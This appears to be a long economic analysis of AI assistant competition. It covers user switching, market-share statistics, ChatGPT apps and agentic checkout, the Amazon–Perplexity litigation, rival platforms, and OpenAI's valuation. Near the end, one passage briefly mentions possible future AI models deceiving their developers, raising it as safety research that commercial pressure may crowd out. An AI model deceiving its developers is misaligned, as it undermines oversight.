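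Users often replace models quickly, even when they stay with the same supplier. On OpenRouter, the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' leading models were hardly affected. Many of Anthropic's customers were plainly willing to change models, but in this case they switched to another Anthropic model.

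Customers who seemed loyal to Anthropic may have stayed because they liked how Claude models behave, or because they had built their software around them. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

Larger businesses made a similar change. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use and that most organisations ran several models at once. Menlo estimated that business spending on this kind of access grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. With growth that fast, Anthropic could have taken the lead by winning most of the new spending, even if few of OpenAI's customers left.

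### ChatGPT has less than half the users but most of the use

In June 2026, several news outlets, citing the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, reported that ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen below 50% for the first time. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) described users as "migrating between different assistants". Another tracker, Graphite, later estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of the activity on six chatbots.

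| Assistant | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share of users | Share of sessions, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.1 billion | 46.4% | Over 81% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | Under 10% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | Under 10% |

The user figures are from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), and the session figures are from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). A session is one visit to the website or one use of the app.

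Dividing users by share gives a total of about 2.4 billion for each of the three assistants. Sensor Tower therefore seems to have added up the monthly users of every assistant, counting a person who uses three of them three times. This makes the shares a poor guide to how many people have left. If 100 people use only ChatGPT, its share is 100%. If they all start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops to 50%, although nobody has left.

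Sessions are closer to a measure of reliance. Very roughly, the figures imply more than 50 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user. The two trackers covered different months and use different methods, and Graphite's count probably misses people who use Gemini inside Gmail or Google Search. But the difference is large, and it fits Zou's finding that ChatGPT leads by much more as people's main assistant than as one they have used in the past month.

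Graphite's count leaves out Meta AI and Copilot. Meta AI probably has few sessions for its audience size, since hardly anyone in Zou's survey used it as their main assistant.

Payment is another sign of commitment. Zou found that 34% of Claude's users were on a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's, 28% of Copilot's and 18% of Gemini's. These figures include plans that an employer or school pays for. Claude's share is the highest of the four even though it has far fewer users than ChatGPT, perhaps because people seek it out for demanding work such as coding.

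Churn would be more informative than any of these figures, because an assistant can lose many customers and still grow by attracting more new ones. For example, ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, which could mean that the same people kept using it about as much as before, or that many left and newcomers replaced them.

### When many users left at once

Many people left ChatGPT in February 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense. TechCrunch reported that uninstalls of the app rose 295%. These users apparently cared more about their objections to the agreement than about whatever they had stored in ChatGPT.

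A 295% surge means uninstalls roughly quadrupled, but the people who uninstalled could still be a small share of a very large audience. Someone can also delete the app, keep the account and come back a month later with all their old chats. By June, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users, so any losses were too small or too brief to stop its growth.

ChatGPT's share of users, which had stayed above half until January, fell below half at around the same time. The protest may have contributed, but Gemini and Claude were gaining users anyway. The episode is better evidence that people can leave quickly when they are angry than that they would leave for a slightly better product. Losing two years of chats and spending an afternoon on the move may not deter an angry user, but it might deter someone comparing two similar assistants.

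### Nearly all the evidence predates OpenAI's new features

Most of this evidence predates OpenAI's login, which reached its first partners at the end of July 2026, and subscription sharing and dots, which followed at the end of September. The Azure data end in June 2025, and Nagle and Yue's end in September 2025. Awan and colleagues ran their survey in late 2025, Sensor Tower's user counts are from May 2026, and Zou's survey is from June 2026. Taboga's last figures are from July 2026, but they cover developers who buy tokens, whom a ChatGPT login would hardly affect.

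Only Graphite's September count comes later, and it barely overlaps with subscription sharing. ChatGPT's sessions began rising again in July, when the login had barely started, so the login probably didn't cause the increase. These studies were done too early to show whether the new features make people less likely to switch. At the time, most people had little more to leave behind than their chat history and a memory summary.

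In later data, the people who connect the most apps and share their subscription with the most partners will probably be those who already like ChatGPT best. They would stay longer than other users even if the features had no effect on them, so simply comparing their churn with everyone else's would overstate the features' effect.

OpenAI could get a better answer by offering a feature to a random half of its subscribers and waiting for a rival to release a better model or cut its price. If fewer people left from the half with the feature, that would show that the feature made subscribers more likely to stay. It wouldn't show whether they stayed because the feature made ChatGPT more useful or because it made leaving harder. To find out, OpenAI could help some subscribers with the feature move their connections and automations to the rival, and see how many then left.

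## How do app makers and rival platforms respond?

A company that puts an app in ChatGPT can reach some of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, but may lose much of its direct contact with them. On its own website, a travel company sees what people search for, shows them advertising, offers them a hire car and takes their payment. Inside ChatGPT, it might only receive a request for hotels in Lisbon and send back a list.

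Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on how many of those customers the company would have had anyway. Suppose a shop earns $14 per order on its own site, including advertising and extras, but $10 per order through ChatGPT, which would bring it 1,000 orders. If the shop is little known and only 100 of those buyers would have found it on their own, it earns $10,000 by joining and $1,400 by staying out. If it is a famous retailer and 900 would have come anyway, it still earns $10,000 by joining but would earn $12,600 by staying out.

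The calculation for the famous retailer assumes that its customers will still come if it refuses to join ChatGPT. If a competitor joins and takes 300 of them, the retailer earns only $8,400 by staying out and would do better by joining. Large companies might therefore all prefer that nobody joined, but join anyway because each fears being left out.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, the interviewer asked whether OpenAI could now dictate terms to a company like Zillow. Altman replied that OpenAI had turned down a design that would have been slightly more convenient for users but terrible for partners. ChatGPT could have searched for homes and displayed the results in its own format, which would have left Zillow supplying data while its customers dealt only with the assistant. Instead, ChatGPT mentions Zillow by name, displays Zillow's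 own interface and lets people link their Zillow accounts.

OpenAI chose that design and could change it, so app makers have reason to be careful. When OpenAI launched apps, The Information compared the plan to Facebook's efforts fifteen years earlier, which had left app makers exposed to Facebook's rule changes.

### Six months of apps

Many partners limited what their ChatGPT apps could do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), which drew on interviews with app makers, reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 apps in March 2026, almost six months after the launch, but that they were hidden away.

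PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* reports that the apps had brought partners little traffic. Some companies had left out functions to keep their customer relationships and payments, and some found that people were reluctant to give an AI assistant their card details. Others complained that OpenAI was slow to approve apps and gave them little usage data. Most apps sent people out of ChatGPT to finish a booking or purchase, according to Hospitality.today's *ChatGBT app store struggles to gain traction* (2026), and developers struggled with bugs and poor documentation.

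These problems make each other worse. A hotel app that can search but not book gives people little reason to open it, and a hotel company that sees few visitors has little reason to add booking. Without usage data, the company also can't tell whether people dislike the app or never find it. The interviews don't show how common each complaint was, and "little traffic" may mean something different to Booking.com than to a small company. OpenAI didn't dispute the criticism, and a spokesperson said it was still early and that parts of the developer experience needed to improve.

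OpenAI has since fixed some of these problems. Since September, apps with a sidebar icon have been much easier to find again. OpenAI also lets eligible server updates go live without a new upload, though new plugins still need a review.

App makers have made less progress on income. In December 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways for them to earn money besides selling physical goods, including selling digital goods. A year later, its guidelines still generally limit sales through plugins to physical goods. It is also unclear whether traffic has improved, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people use outside apps.

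Businesses can now appear in ChatGPT without building an app. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a Business Hub, where companies can claim a profile and update their catalogue, prices and availability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Some American online businesses can also set up an agent that answers questions about their products. A small shop might welcome this because it takes little work. But the shop supplies the data and ChatGPT talks to the customer, which is close to the arrangement Altman said he had avoided for Zillow.

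### Who controls a purchase in ChatGPT?

OpenAI first tried to host the whole purchase in ChatGPT. In September 2025, it launched Instant Checkout with Stripe, a payments company. Users could choose a product and pay without leaving the chat, while the seller processed and delivered the order and paid OpenAI a small fee.

Stratechery's interviewer pointed out that some social networks had abandoned similar checkouts because shoppers bought less through them than on sellers' own sites. Altman thought Instant Checkout would be better for everyone as long as sellers kept their direct relationship with customers. He conceded that "maybe we will learn some lesson that everybody else learned".

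Walmart's experience suggests that OpenAI did. From November 2025, Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy in the chat as those who clicked through to Walmart's website.

The comparison may exaggerate how bad the checkout was, because people who click through to a shop may be readier to buy. Instant Checkout could also handle only one item at a time when it launched, which made it unsuitable for a week's groceries. Walmart still judged it a failure and ended the trial.

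Walmart now runs its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Shoppers log in to their Walmart account, see the same basket as on Walmart's site, and pay in Walmart's system. Walmart therefore still knows who the customer is and handles the basket and payment, while OpenAI gives it access to ChatGPT's users.

In March 2026, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout and turned to retailers' own apps, saying this would give sellers more control. EconoTimes describes the checkout as discontinued, but OpenAI still lets a few marketplaces take payment inside the chat. OpenAI also kept working on payments, and in June, Visa agreed to connect its payment network to ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026).

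The latest version is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) explains that the user adds a card once and then asks an agent, called a dot, to buy something. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a payment token, a temporary substitute with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with this token, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

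| Way of buying | Introduced or emphasised | Where the customer pays | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 | In ChatGPT | Provides the checkout and charges the seller a fee |
| Retailers' own apps | March 2026 | In the retailer's system | Provides the audience |
| ChatGPT Wallet | November 2026 | At the shop, through an agent | Provides the agent and the approval step, and takes no cut for now |

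So far, sellers have kept control of most of the transaction. With ChatGPT Wallet, they still decide prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as a way to pay that works with businesses' existing systems. Wallet is also small. It began with American subscribers to the Pro plan, who are only some of ChatGPT's nearly 100 million paying users (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

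OpenAI may not need to own the checkout. It expects people will eventually let their agents buy things without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or dates. An agent with a monthly grocery budget would choose the shop as well as the groceries. A shop could then control its entire checkout and still lose the sale because the agent chose another shop.

### Amazon refuses

Some companies don't want agents on their sites. United Airlines announced two days before Wallet's launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. Amazon has gone furthest by also taking the matter to court.

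On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet web browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon had already tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued, but an appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

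On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw the order out. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers.

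Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. The judges decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The court wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

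The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the lower court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeals court had left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service.

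The ruling may protect Perplexity more than it protects OpenAI. Dots run in the cloud, so when one visits an online shop, the connection presumably comes from a machine that OpenAI runs. WSGR Data Advisor advises agent makers to avoid this kind of direct connection. Agents that run on a person's own phone or laptop seem legally safer, which could help Apple, Google and Microsoft because they make those devices' operating systems.

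The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to allow agents on its site. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September, ten days after the Ninth Circuit confirmed its decision. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon says it blocked Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself, seems to store customers' login details, and copies data from their accounts. It also says agents skip its personalised pages and ignore people's shopping history when showing them products. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, because an agent with someone's Amazon login could order almost anything in their name.

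Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with adverts, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024. A person looking for batteries may notice a sponsored brand and buy it, but an agent told to find the cheapest ones has no reason to favour that brand. Amazon could sincerely worry about security and also want to protect this income.

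Amazon says that agents buying from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, but its own conduct has been less consistent. Its Buy for Me feature, launched in 2025, buys from other shops' websites, and in January 2026 some small shop owners complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

Amazon can refuse ChatGPT's agents because its customers will probably shop there anyway. For a small shop, the main effect of blocking the agents would be lost orders. OpenAI expects some shops' fraud systems to block agents by mistake, and it has published instructions on how to let them in.

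### Rivals with products people already use

OpenAI has to negotiate for access to other companies' services, while several of its rivals own services that people already use every day.

Google puts Gemini on Android phones and in Chrome, Gmail and Google Docs. People who already keep their mail and files with Google have fewer accounts to connect, so switching to Gemini takes them less work than switching to Claude. If they later leave Gemini, their mail and files stay where they are. Google's advantage is therefore more in attracting users than in keeping them, which fits Zou's figures for Gemini.

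Microsoft sells Copilot alongside Office, mostly to employers. In January 2025, it also added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for households and raised the American price by $3 a month. Subscribers could move to a plan without Copilot, but those who did nothing paid more. Microsoft used subscribers' reluctance to leave Word and Excel to sell them an assistant they might not have chosen. Microsoft relies less on a single model maker than it once did, because business users have been able to choose Claude models in parts of Copilot since 2025.

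Meta has placed Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In October 2025, it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business tools to bar general-purpose assistants from January 2026. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, according to OpenAI. Competition authorities objected. Although Meta had barred other companies' assistants from WhatsApp, it later declined when Amazon asked it to keep Muse off Amazon's service. In Zou's survey, few people relied on Meta AI, but the survey came before Muse, so it is too early to say whether a more capable agent will do better.

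Apple controls the iPhone, so it doesn't need the best model of its own. It built ChatGPT into Siri in December 2024 as an option for questions Siri couldn't answer. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would form the basis of a more capable Siri. This is worrying for OpenAI because Apple can replace the model behind Siri while its customers keep the same phone and assistant.

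Anthropic has no phone, search engine or office software, and relies on people using its products for work. It reaches programmers through Claude Code and companies through connections to their files and messaging. It also sells its models through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a firm can buy Claude from a supplier it already pays. Anthropic has reserved its subscription discount for its own tools. Its reliance on developers makes it more dependent on having an excellent model, because developers notice when a competitor's model is better or cheaper, and many can test it the same day.

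Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, owns most of the kinds of services that OpenAI has to negotiate access to. In January 2026, it connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping site Taobao, its travel service Fliggy, its maps, and the payment service Alipay, which is run by an affiliate. People could ask for a meal or a flight and pay in the chat. Alibaba didn't need an outside retailer's agreement because it controlled the shop as well as the assistant. However, it has an obvious reason to make the assistant favour its own services.

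In December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps by tapping the screen on the phone owner's behalf. WeChat, Taobao and Alipay soon restricted it, and ByteDance reduced what Doubao could do. Chinese and American companies seem to respond similarly when another company's agent uses their services, even with the customer's permission.

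### Low prices now, and perhaps higher ones later

Klemperer's theory predicts that assistant companies will offer bargains while many people have no regular assistant, and they have done so. Within days of each other in late 2025, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, and Google offered customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of a Gemini plan. In early 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for a Lunar New Year promotion that let people order free bubble tea through Qwen.

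A giveaway pays off only if enough people stay. Suppose a free year costs the company $30 in computing per customer, and each customer who stays brings in $30 of profit every year after that. If half the customers leave each year, the company can expect $15 per original customer in the second year, $7.50 in the third and so on, for a total of $30, which just covers the cost. If only a fifth leave each year, the total is $120. The offer could therefore make sense for a company with loyal customers but waste money if customers tend to move from one free trial to the next.

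OpenAI also offers businesses generous terms. It takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, and it lets partners use its customers' ChatGPT plans instead of paying for AI themselves. But OpenAI could introduce a commission later, and a shop that had come to rely on agents for a third of its orders would find it hard to refuse.

There is little evidence yet of the second half of the pattern, in which a company raises prices once customers can't easily leave. Microsoft's increase comes closest, but people were attached to Office, and they got a new product for the extra $3. OpenAI announced a cut to Pro subscribers' usage and then cancelled it, which suggests it worried about losing them.

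### Copying, and building for everyone

Assistant companies copy each other's features within months. After OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, Microsoft and Google announced checkouts for their own assistants in January 2026. Claude began displaying outside companies' interactive apps the same month, less than four months after ChatGPT did. OpenAI has followed others too. Meta introduced Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI launched dots later that month, though it must have started working on them before Muse was introduced.

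This copying makes it hard for one company to win customers with a feature for long, but it can also make customers across the whole market less willing to switch. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse all offer agents that learn their owner's habits, nobody has to choose ChatGPT to get one, but each person may become attached to the one they have trained.

App makers respond by building for several assistants, which protects them if one fails or changes its rules. Walmart put its shopping chatbot, Sparky, in both ChatGPT and Gemini, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this approach fairly cheap for smaller companies.

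Competition among assistant companies may do less to protect app makers from high charges. Altman told Stratechery that most people will want a single AI service, but he bet against one company winning the whole consumer market. If he is right on both counts, each assistant will have its own loyal customers. A hotel chain that wants to reach them all must then deal with every assistant company, and each can charge for access to customers the chain can't reach through the others. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, and it means assistant companies might compete fiercely for users but hardly at all for app makers.

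When people use two assistants, each assistant has less control over businesses' access to them. But more than half of Zou's respondents relied on one assistant for everything, and a hotel chain that isn't available in that assistant may never reach them.

### Does this affect the race for better models?

Competition between platforms could, in principle, either slow the race for better models or speed it up. A company whose customers find it hard to leave can fall slightly behind without losing them, so it has less reason to hurry. But if new customers are likely to stay for years, a company has reason to spend more to have the best model when they choose.

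OpenAI's behaviour in December 2025 favours the second view. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests, and Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red". According to press reports of the memo, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on agents for health and shopping so that more people could work on improving ChatGPT. If its managers had believed users were locked in, they could have carried on with advertising. The memo also shows that building platform features and improving models draw on the same staff.

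By mid-2026, OpenAI was emphasising the platform again while still releasing new models. It was rebuilding ChatGPT as a "superapp" with agents, coding tools and outside apps, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). A senior employee told the Financial Times that "Chat is dead", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns ChatGPT Into a Platform Play*.

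There is little evidence about how much AI companies spend on safety. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He left before OpenAI had apps, a login for other services, or dots, so his criticism is about commercial pressure in general. AI companies don't publish comparable figures for safety spending, so it is hard to check whether its share fell as they built these features.

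Platforms give companies a commercial reason to spend on some kinds of safety. Shops won't accept an agent that buys the wrong things, and customers won't give it a card if thieves can misuse it, so OpenAI gains directly from Wallet's approval step. Research on whether a much more capable future model might deceive its developers doesn't bring in shops or cardholders. A company under pressure to match Muse or Gemini by next month could spend more on safeguards like the approval step and less on such research, but no public figures show whether any company has.

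## Can owning user activity justify the valuations?

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in 2025. By the spring of 2026 its valuation was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), and in November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). OpenAI still spends more than twice what it earns, so these valuations depend on profits it has yet to make. By one account, those profits will come because OpenAI holds much of what people do with AI and can charge for it even if rivals' models are just as good.

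### Two billion users at $5 a month

The case for the valuations assumes that models will become similar and cheap. Several companies already sell models of roughly equal quality, so competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Lasting profit then has to come from something rivals can't copy. Proponents think this will be user activity, meaning the questions people ask, the purchases they consider and the work they hand over. A company that owns this activity can charge subscriptions, sell advertising and take commissions.

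OpenAI has made a similar case. In January 2026 it said it earned money from subscriptions and usage fees and could add commerce and advertising as people came to ChatGPT to make decisions (Chowdhry 2026, *OpenAI*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it could become "an operating layer for knowledge work" (Constellation Research, *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*).

In 2025, an OpenAI investor calculated that if ChatGPT had 2 billion users and earned $5 a month from each, it would take in $120 billion a year. At a valuation of $500 billion, investors would be paying about four times yearly revenue, which is cheap for a company with good profit margins. The calculation doesn't depend on OpenAI having the best model. In *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, the columnist Matt Levine (2025) recalled Altman's 2019 business plan to build a superintelligence and ask it how to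 make money. Owning users is a much more ordinary plan, and an investor can believe in it without expecting superintelligence.

The valuation has risen by 150% since the investor made that calculation. To keep the same ratio at $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need $300 billion in annual revenue, or $12.50 a month from each of 2 billion people. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a similar figure in 2030, more than $280 billion.

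### What OpenAI earns now

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. It rose to $10 billion in the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The breakdown below uses figures that 孙 (2026) collected from Friar and others in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

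| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Businesses | About $5 billion, double the previous quarter |
| Consumers, including advertising | About $5 billion, up 20% |
| Advertising alone | About $0.25 billion, based on August's rate of $1 billion a year |
| Commissions on purchases | No published figure; OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases for now |

The consumer half of revenue comes to about $1.40 a month for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with $5 in the investor's calculation. Nearly all of that revenue comes from the almost 100 million people who pay, at roughly $16 a month each. Advertising brings in less than $1 a year for each of the 1.1 billion who don't pay.

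If ChatGPT reached 2 billion users and the same share paid the same amount as now, subscriptions would bring in about $33 billion a year. The other $87 billion would have to come from free users, at about $48 a year each, roughly fifty times what advertising earns from each of them now. Without that advertising revenue, nearly a third of all users would have to pay for a subscription.

Fifty times is a high multiple, but OpenAI had been selling adverts for less than 200 days when it reached the $1 billion rate, so the present figure is a poor guide to what advertising could eventually earn. Subscriptions have a longer record. In the third quarter, OpenAI's paying users grew by about 22 million, or around 28%, while its consumer revenue grew by only 20%. Some of the new subscribers joined late in the quarter and paid for only part of it, and others may have chosen cheaper plans, such as ChatGPT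 Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States.

OpenAI's losses are growing too, though more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted operating loss, which excludes some costs such as staff shares, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

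### How much is lock-in worth?

Klemperer's pattern of low prices followed by high ones could explain these losses. OpenAI would offer ChatGPT for free now and recover the cost once people found it hard to leave. But in his simplest models, rivals compete for the same customers until the early discounts use up all the later profit. If Google and Meta are also giving assistants away, OpenAI might charge high prices in 2030 and only recover what it spent in 2026.

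The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian give a way to put a number on lock-in. In *Information Rules* (1999), they argue that a supplier's existing customers are worth their total switching costs, plus whatever the supplier gains from having a better product or lower costs. Suppose a rival's assistant is just as good and costs as much to run, and moving to it would cost a customer $75. If the present supplier plans to overcharge that customer by $80 over the years, in today's money, the rival can offer its service at cost and the customer gains $5 by moving. The supplier therefore can't get more than $75 out of the customer's reluctance to move. (The total also includes anything the rival has to spend on setting the customer up.)

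A valuation of $852 billion, divided among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, comes to $710 each. The earlier rough estimate was $75 for someone moving five connected accounts and three automations, and most users have much less to move. By Shapiro and Varian's rule, lock-in would explain only about a tenth of the valuation even if every user had that much to move.

The estimate leaves out emotional attachment and the difficulty of leaving colleagues behind, both of which could be large for some people. Subscription sharing could also raise the switching cost, because a person who leaves has to replace the lost AI usage every month. If that usage would cost $6 a month elsewhere, the switching cost grows by $72 a year. But OpenAI has to pay for the computing that usage requires, so only part of the $72 could become profit.

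Most of the $710 must therefore rest on something else, such as a better product, cheaper computing, a network effect or future growth.

### The profit needed from each user

A second calculation shows how much OpenAI would have to earn from each person. Let m be the yearly margin on a user, meaning what they bring in minus the cost of serving them. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking risk, and let c be churn. Adding up the margins from all future years, each one smaller because some users have left and because later money is worth less today, gives

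value of a user = m ÷ (r + c)

At a discount rate of 10%, a user is worth five times their yearly margin if churn is 10%, and two and a half times if churn is 30%. The table shows the margins that would justify two valuations of OpenAI if its current users were its only asset.

| Valuation | Per weekly user | Yearly margin needed, 10% churn | Yearly margin needed, 30% churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $710 | $142 | $284 |
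| $1.25 trillion (sought in late 2026) | $1,042 | $208 | $417 |

OpenAI's revenue from all sources, at the third quarter's rate, is about $33 a year per weekly user, and that is before any costs.

The formula also shows why assistant companies care so much about retention. If OpenAI cut churn from 30% to 10%, each user would be worth twice as much, even if they paid no more. OpenAI doesn't publish its churn. The research firm PitchBook (2026) describes retention in consumer AI as "behavioral rather than contractual", meaning that people stay because they are used to the product, and most can cancel at the end of the month.

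The calculation leaves out a lot, most of which would help OpenAI, and the biggest omission is growth. If the margin on each user rises by g a year, the formula becomes m ÷ (r + c − g). With 10% churn and a margin growing by 15% a year, the $142 falls to about $36. No company can sustain that growth forever, and the formula breaks down if g reaches r + c, but the example shows how sensitive the answer is to growth. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026.

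Businesses now provide half of OpenAI's revenue. If they also account for half of its $852 billion valuation, the margin needed from each user halves, to between $71 and $142. The valuation included $122 billion of new investment, and OpenAI had fewer users in March than the 1.2 billion it reported in October.

OpenAI's margin on users has to cover training new models and building data centres, as well as the cost of answering questions. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. Investors have to supply that money, more than $230 for each current user, before they see any return.

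### Benedict Evans's reply

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that OpenAI had a huge audience but very little hold on it. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of users paid, and OpenAI's end-of-year promotion showed that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans called this usage "a mile wide but an inch deep". He also doubted that a better model would help much, since a person who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week may not think of anything next week either.

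Light use weakens the case for lock-in. Someone who asks a question every few days has little history to lose, gets little from the assistant's memory, and may not notice differences between models.

Evans's second objection is that OpenAI has no network effect. Microsoft's Windows had one because its users attracted developers, whose software attracted more users. Evans sees no equivalent for AI models, because a company that adds AI to its product sends requests to a model in the cloud, and its customers don't know or care whose model it is. He also counts memory as stickiness, not a network effect.

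He expects developers to build for several assistants, because supporting both ChatGPT and Gemini takes much less code than writing one app for the iPhone and another for Android, and AI can write some of it. He also criticises what he calls the "widget fallacy", the belief that many complicated products will fit into one simple interface. In practice, he argues, people soon hit an exception that needs the product's own screens and a human decision. Companies also don't want to become a data feed for somebody else. Instacart makes all its profits from showing adverts, so it has an obvious reason not to let ChatGPT handle the shopping. OpenAI plans to connect everything through a ChatGPT account, but he wonders whether people want the same login for a dating app, a property site and their employer's personnel system.

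Evans also questions whether the winner among assistants would earn much. A chatbot, like a web browser, is a box for typing in and a box for reading the answer, and it is hard to make one very different from another. Netscape, an early browser company, lost to Microsoft, which could put its own browser on every Windows computer. Google and Meta can now distribute their assistants in the same way. But winning the browser market mattered little to Microsoft, because other companies made the valuable things that people used browsers for. If that happens again, OpenAI could have its 2 billion users and still fail to earn $5 a month from each of them.

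His last target is the idea that OpenAI's spending on computing feeds on itself. Chowdhry gives the figures that OpenAI presented in January, which put annualised revenue beside the power capacity of its computers:

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
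| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

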